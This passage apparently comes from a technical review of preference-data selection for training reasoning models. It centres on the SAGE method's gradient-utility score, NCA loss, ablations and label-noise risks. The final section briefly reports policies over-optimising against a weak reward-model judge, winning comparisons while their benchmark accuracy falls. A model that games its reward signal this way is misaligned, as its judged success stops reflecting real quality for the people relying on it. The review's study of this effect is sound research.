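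Computing the token weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but a developer can reuse them for later runs on the same data. The weights come from the starting model and stay fixed while the policy changes, so lowering a given token's probability may be safe at the start of training but not later.

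## Selecting pairs by how useful their gradients are

Giving a pair a weight of zero removes it from the update. If the training program identifies such pairs in advance, it can skip their backward pass, which computes the gradients and usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reasoning models with a method called SAGE (Stability-Aware Gradient Efficiency), which is designed to drop pairs that the policy has already learned and pairs whose updates would be unreliable.

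### Gradient and curvature

Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the correct ordering of a pair with margin m. The DPO weight is 1 − p, which is the size of the loss's slope with respect to m. Wu and colleagues treat this slope as a measure of how much the policy can learn from the pair.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the margin changes. For this loss it equals p(1 − p). Where curvature is high, a small move by the policy makes the slope out of date, so a step based on it is less reliable. Wu and colleagues combine the two quantities in one score:

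gradient utility = (1 − p)² / ( p(1 − p) + ε )

The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. With ε near zero, the score takes these values:

| p | Margin | Loss | Slope | Curvature | Gradient utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The highest scores go to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly with confidence, which Wu and colleagues call "stable confident errors".

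The formula comes from Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose the length of a step. The predicted fall in the loss from one step is half of slope²/curvature. This prediction is poor for the pairs that score highest. At p = 0.1, the predicted fall is 4.5, but the loss is only 2.3. Ordinary training doesn't take Newton steps either, so the score is useful only for ranking pairs.

### The noise-contrastive loss

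SAGE trains with Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), a loss that Chen, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. It treats training as a guessing game about single responses, in which the policy's implicit reward has to indicate whether a response came from the optimal policy or from the reference model. With r_c and r_r for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on a preference pair is

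−log σ(r_c) − ½ · log σ(−r_c) − ½ · log σ(−r_r)

The first term raises the chosen response's reward, and the other two lower both rewards. For the chosen response, the opposing terms balance at a reward of log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the policy is then 1,024 times as likely as the reference model to write that response. The push on the rejected response is always downwards but weakens as its reward falls.

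DPO constrains only the difference between the two rewards, whereas NCA constrains each one. In the earlier example where both responses became less likely, r_c is −1 and r_r is −3. There, NCA pushes the chosen response up five times as hard as DPO does and pushes the rejected one down a fifth as hard. At the start of training, however, NCA pushes both responses equally hard, as DPO always does, so the first updates can still make the chosen response less likely.

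Chen and colleagues compared the losses on pairs of worked solutions. Mixtral-8×7B, a non-reasoning model, averaged 56.3% on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks before preference training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) then used NCA on long traces, some over 32,000 tokens. Their 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 73.0% to 75.8% on the 2024 AIME and fell from 64.3% to 63.4% on the 2025 AIME.

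Wu and colleagues' formula for NCA computes the response weights from the policy's own implicit rewards, whereas the original NCA uses the rewards or labels in the dataset. This is probably a notation error, because the formula as written would contain no information about which response is better.

### How SAGE chooses its pairs

The training data consisted of 4,134 mathematics pairs. Wu and colleagues started with 3,000 Light-R1 pairs and removed repeated questions and pairs whose two final answers were identical, which left 1,659. To make the other 2,475, they had a small reasoning model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, attempt problems from the Light-R1 fine-tuning data and kept its wrong answers as rejected responses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen responses in both sets.

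DeepSeek-V3 then judged how obvious each preference was and rated the rejected response from 1 to 5. These labels sort the pairs into 2,674 easy, 1,046 medium and 414 hard. SAGE uses the labels only to decide when a pair comes up. It divides the data into separate pools and works through them in order. The first pools are 90% easy and 10% medium, and the mix shifts gradually to 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard.

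When a new pool begins, every 25 steps, the current policy scores all its pairs with a forward pass. The score differs from the gradient utility defined above, because SAGE computes a utility for each response and divides the sum by length:

score = ( utility of chosen response + utility of rejected response ) / total tokens in both responses

p is σ(r_c) for the chosen response and σ(−r_r) for the rejected one. SAGE sorts the pool by this score, trains on the top part and discards the rest. The share it keeps falls from 100% at the start to 40% at the end.

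Before SAGE, *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) selected samples within each DPO batch according to the model's current state. SAGE's contribution is a score meant to account for stability.

SAGE saves little or no computation. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, ordinary training takes the equivalent of three forward passes per pair. SAGE uses one forward pass to score each pair and the equivalent of three more to train on each pair it keeps, for a total of 3.1 per pair if it keeps 70% on average. It saves computation only if it keeps fewer than two-thirds of the pairs. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues report fewer training tokens but a similar running time.

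### Evidence of drift and instability

Two measurements on the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct motivated the design. In the first, Wu and colleagues scored all 4,134 pairs after 50, 150 and 250 training steps. The rank correlation between the early and late scores was below 0.5, so a subset chosen at step 50 would be a poor choice by step 250. The scores drift partly because training on a pair normally lowers its score, and with 16 pairs per batch, the policy has trained on about 800 pairs by step 50 and about 4,000 by step 250.

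Wu and colleagues also measured gradient spikes, which they define as steps whose gradient is more than twice the recent median size. For each pair, they estimated the curvature of the loss along that pair's own gradient. Pairs in the top quarter for curvature coincided with spikes in 21% of the steps they took part in, compared with 5% for the pairs that SAGE kept. The two groups overlap whenever SAGE keeps more than three-quarters of a pool, as it does at the start.

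This measured curvature is also different from p(1 − p). It is taken with respect to the model's parameters, so it depends on how sensitive the margin is to them. If one pair's margin is three times as sensitive as another's, its gradient is three times as large at the same p, and the main part of its curvature is nine times as large. An association between measured curvature and spikes is therefore almost inevitable, and it doesn't show that p(1 − p) predicts them.

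SAGE's score reflects this sensitivity only indirectly, through the division by length. Longer traces tend to have larger gradients, so SAGE's training may be smoother largely because it keeps shorter pairs. The lengths of the pairs it kept would help settle this, but Wu and colleagues don't report them.

### Accuracy after training

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The random subset has the same size as SAGE's selection.

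| Model | Before preference training | NCA, random subset | NCA, all pairs | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 35.5% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.1% | 43.9% | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 55.1% | 54.0% | 56.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 69.8% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.8% |

SAGE has the best average at every model size, but each result comes from a single training run and two of the benchmarks are small. At 7 billion parameters, SAGE's scores correspond to 10 of 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and 28 of 40 on the 2023 AMC, compared with 8 and 25 for training on all pairs. The five extra problems account for almost three-quarters of SAGE's lead. Wen and colleagues found that AIME scores for one long-reasoning model could differ by more than 3 points between evaluations that used 16 or fewer samples per problem.

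The strongest evidence is a repeat of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with five random seeds. SAGE averaged 37.3% and training on all pairs averaged 36.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and a paired test gave a p-value of about 0.008. Excluding the two small competitions, SAGE still leads by about 1.0 point. The gain at this model size appears to be real but modest.

Training on all pairs scored higher than SAGE on OlympiadBench for the 7-billion-parameter model (46.5% against 45.5%) and the Qwen3 model (63.3% against 62.2%). At 1.5 billion parameters, both methods lowered that score, from 22.7% to 21.5% with SAGE and to 20.0% with all pairs. Training on all pairs also scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge (26.9% against 26.5%). Each of these differences is small enough to be due to chance.

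Some of SAGE's gain on the 7-billion-parameter model may also come from recovering an ability that the previous training stage had damaged. Supervised fine-tuning on Light-R1 traces had raised the model's average but cut its score on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, from 37.1% to 28.3%. SAGE brought the Minerva score back up to 33.1%.

### What the score actually ranks

Wu and colleagues attribute SAGE's success to its avoidance of high curvature. An objection that is not in their paper follows from their formulas.

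With ε near zero, gradient utility simplifies to (1 − p)/p, which equals exp(−m). For any positive ε, utility rises as p falls. The loss and the slope do too, so all three rank pairs in the same order, and dividing by curvature doesn't change the ranking. Slope and curvature both depend only on p, so pairs with the same slope also have the same curvature.

Any difference from ranking by loss must come from the two other steps, summing the two responses' utilities and dividing by length. The sum is exp(−r_c) + exp(r_r), so one very bad response can dominate it. Take two pairs of equal length. In the first, both rewards are −3, and in the second, r_c is −2 and r_r is 2. SAGE's sum is 20.1 for the first and 14.8 for the second, while the NCA loss is 3.10 and 3.25. SAGE ranks the first pair higher because its chosen response has become much less likely, even though its margin is 0 and the other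 pair's is −4. That might help, since NCA is designed to restore such responses, but it is unrelated to avoiding curvature.

Length can matter just as much. While the policy still equals the reference model, every p is 0.5, both utilities are 1, and the score is 2 divided by the number of tokens, so pairs are ranked only by how short they are. This does no harm in the first pool, where SAGE keeps every pair, but the preference for short pairs continues afterwards. A 16,000-token pair must have utilities averaging 4 to match a 4,000-token pair whose utilities are still 1. With β = 0.1, this happens if the chosen response has lost 14 nats of log-probability and the rejected one has gained 14.

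Wu and colleagues regard their ablations as causal confirmation that curvature matters. The next table shows the ablation results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with three comparisons from their main results.

| Selection | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | Gaokao | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 74.8% | 57.2% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| Without difficulty pools | 74.5% | 56.6% | 19.6% | 48.9% | 49.9% |
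| Without scoring | 73.9% | 55.3% | 17.5% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Without slope | 74.0% | 56.0% | 18.0% | 48.1% | 49.0% |
| Without curvature | 73.8% | 55.4% | 17.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Highest NCA loss | 74.5% | 56.8% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Random subset | 73.5% | 56.4% | 19.1% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| All pairs | 74.7% | 56.2% | 19.5% | 47.3% | 49.4% |

Removing curvature lowered accuracy. It changes the balance between error and length but keeps responses of equal length in the same order, so reordering those can't explain the drop. Suppose the remaining score is the squared slope. It rises from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to at most 1, so even the worst possible error raises a pair's score only fourfold. An untouched pair (p = 0.5) of 4,000 tokens would then outrank every pair longer than 16,000 tokens. With curvature in the formula, a bad enough error can outweigh almost any difference in length.

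The ablation is therefore evidence against letting length dominate the ranking. Selection without curvature also did worse on average than a random subset, which fits this reading. Ranking by loss, which orders single responses exactly as the slope does, did much better than selection without curvature. However, each result comes from a single run, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 1 point on both Minerva and Gaokao.

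SAGE scored 1.1 points higher than ranking by loss across all eight benchmarks, but this result also comes from single runs. Ranking pairs by loss divided by length and, in a separate experiment, keeping the shortest pairs would show where that lead comes from.

### Wrong labels and stylistic shortcuts

Like the DPO weight, the gradient utility score doesn't distinguish hard pairs from mislabelled ones, but it increases far more for both. A pair with a margin of −4 has about twice the DPO weight of a pair with a margin of zero, and 55 times the gradient utility. SAGE would almost certainly keep a mislabelled pair with this margin, whereas Selective DPO, which filters out hard pairs, would probably drop it.

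SAGE's data should contain fewer such errors than chat preferences, because its labels come from checking final answers. But answer checks fail most often on hard problems. Wen and colleagues manually examined reinforcement-learning problems that their model never solved, and found that over half of the reference answers were wrong or in a form that the program couldn't verify. A correct solution can similarly be labelled as rejected if it is written in an unexpected form.

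A policy can also learn the wrong thing from correctly labelled pairs. About 60% of SAGE's rejected responses came from one small model, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen ones, so the policy could lower its loss by learning to recognise each model's style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy of a stylistic feature in identifying the chosen response as one half plus half the difference between the rates at which the two models show it. If one model shows the feature in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the feature alone identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy.

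Curci and colleagues trained small chat models on pairs in which a larger model always wrote the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected response. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the average score over four benchmarks fell by 0.1 points, whereas it rose by 4.8 points when many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. In principle SAGE could limit this damage, because a pair that the model can rank correctly by style alone soon gets a low score, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

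### Other ways to choose pairs

Work on chat models gives conflicting advice about low margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs by a margin-based measure of difficulty, and its reward models often matched ones trained on the full data. But in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence, meaning how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient on held-out preferences, and found that pairs with medium influence work best. Training on the third of pairs with the least influence raised the loss on test pairs, and training on the third with the most led to overfitting.

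Pairs with low influence tended to have low margins, so SAGE's rule would favour many of the pairs that did harm there. Keeping only pairs in the middle range on two easily computed measures, one of them the margin, raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model over its starting point from 77.6% to 84.0%, using 64% of the data. The conflict with SAGE may come from the labels. In general chat data, a pair that the policy persistently misranks is more likely to reflect an annotator's taste or mistake than it is in mathematics.

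For reasoning models, several developers instead look for a large gap in quality. *Olmo 3* pairs traces from Qwen3-32B with much worse ones, on the theory that the contrast matters more than the quality of either response. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such pairs on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, taking the chosen traces from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model. A judge rated every trace on five qualities, and the researchers trained on the pairs whose ratings differed most. On hard mathematics, training on all 16,500 pairs gave 60% accuracy, and training on the top 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that. Of the five qualities, the most reliable for selecting pairs was whether each step followed from the previous one.

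These are mostly pairs that SAGE would label easy, and the selection happens once, before training. The two approaches conflict less than they appear to, because SAGE also starts with easy pairs and the judge's ratings don't depend on the policy. Nobody has compared them on the same model and data.

Lee and colleagues also tried pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. The model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics before training, and all four combinations raised this to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when wrong solutions were preferred over right ones. This suggests that wrong labels may do less harm in a short DPO run than the mathematics of DPO implies, and that part of the gain doesn't depend on which response is better, since opposite labels would otherwise have opposite effects.

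Instability can also come from sources other than the pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO with the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. DPO at first made the model less accurate, although the same recipe had worked on an ordinary model. The developers fixed the problem by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts. BVPO addresses another source of instability, the noise from sampling one trace per answer.

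A pair's usefulness also depends on the goal of training. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, wanted shorter traces. They used only problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts, with the shortest solution as the chosen response and the longest as the rejected one. Training a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 800 pairs for 50 steps cut its average output on MATH-500 from 4,223 tokens to 2,033, while accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.4%. These problems would be useless for a method that targets mathematical mistakes, but SAGE's score would not rule them out, because it measures disagreement with whatever labels the developer supplies.

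### Selection and over-optimisation

Wu and colleagues used no reward model and did not report KL divergence or how the implicit rewards changed as accuracy levelled off. Their results therefore provide evidence about stability and efficiency, but little evidence about over-optimisation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different selection method and did look for over-optimisation. It trained chat models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, and compared random pairs with pairs chosen by first taking the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

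With a weak reward model as the judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Choosing pairs actively gave no consistent gain in win rate and did not reliably prevent this drop in accuracy. It did help Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. When trained for harmlessness against the weak judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 points with random pairs, because some runs failed badly, but only 0.4 points with selected pairs. The stronger base models benefited much less. Selection also made each round of training about 20 times slower.
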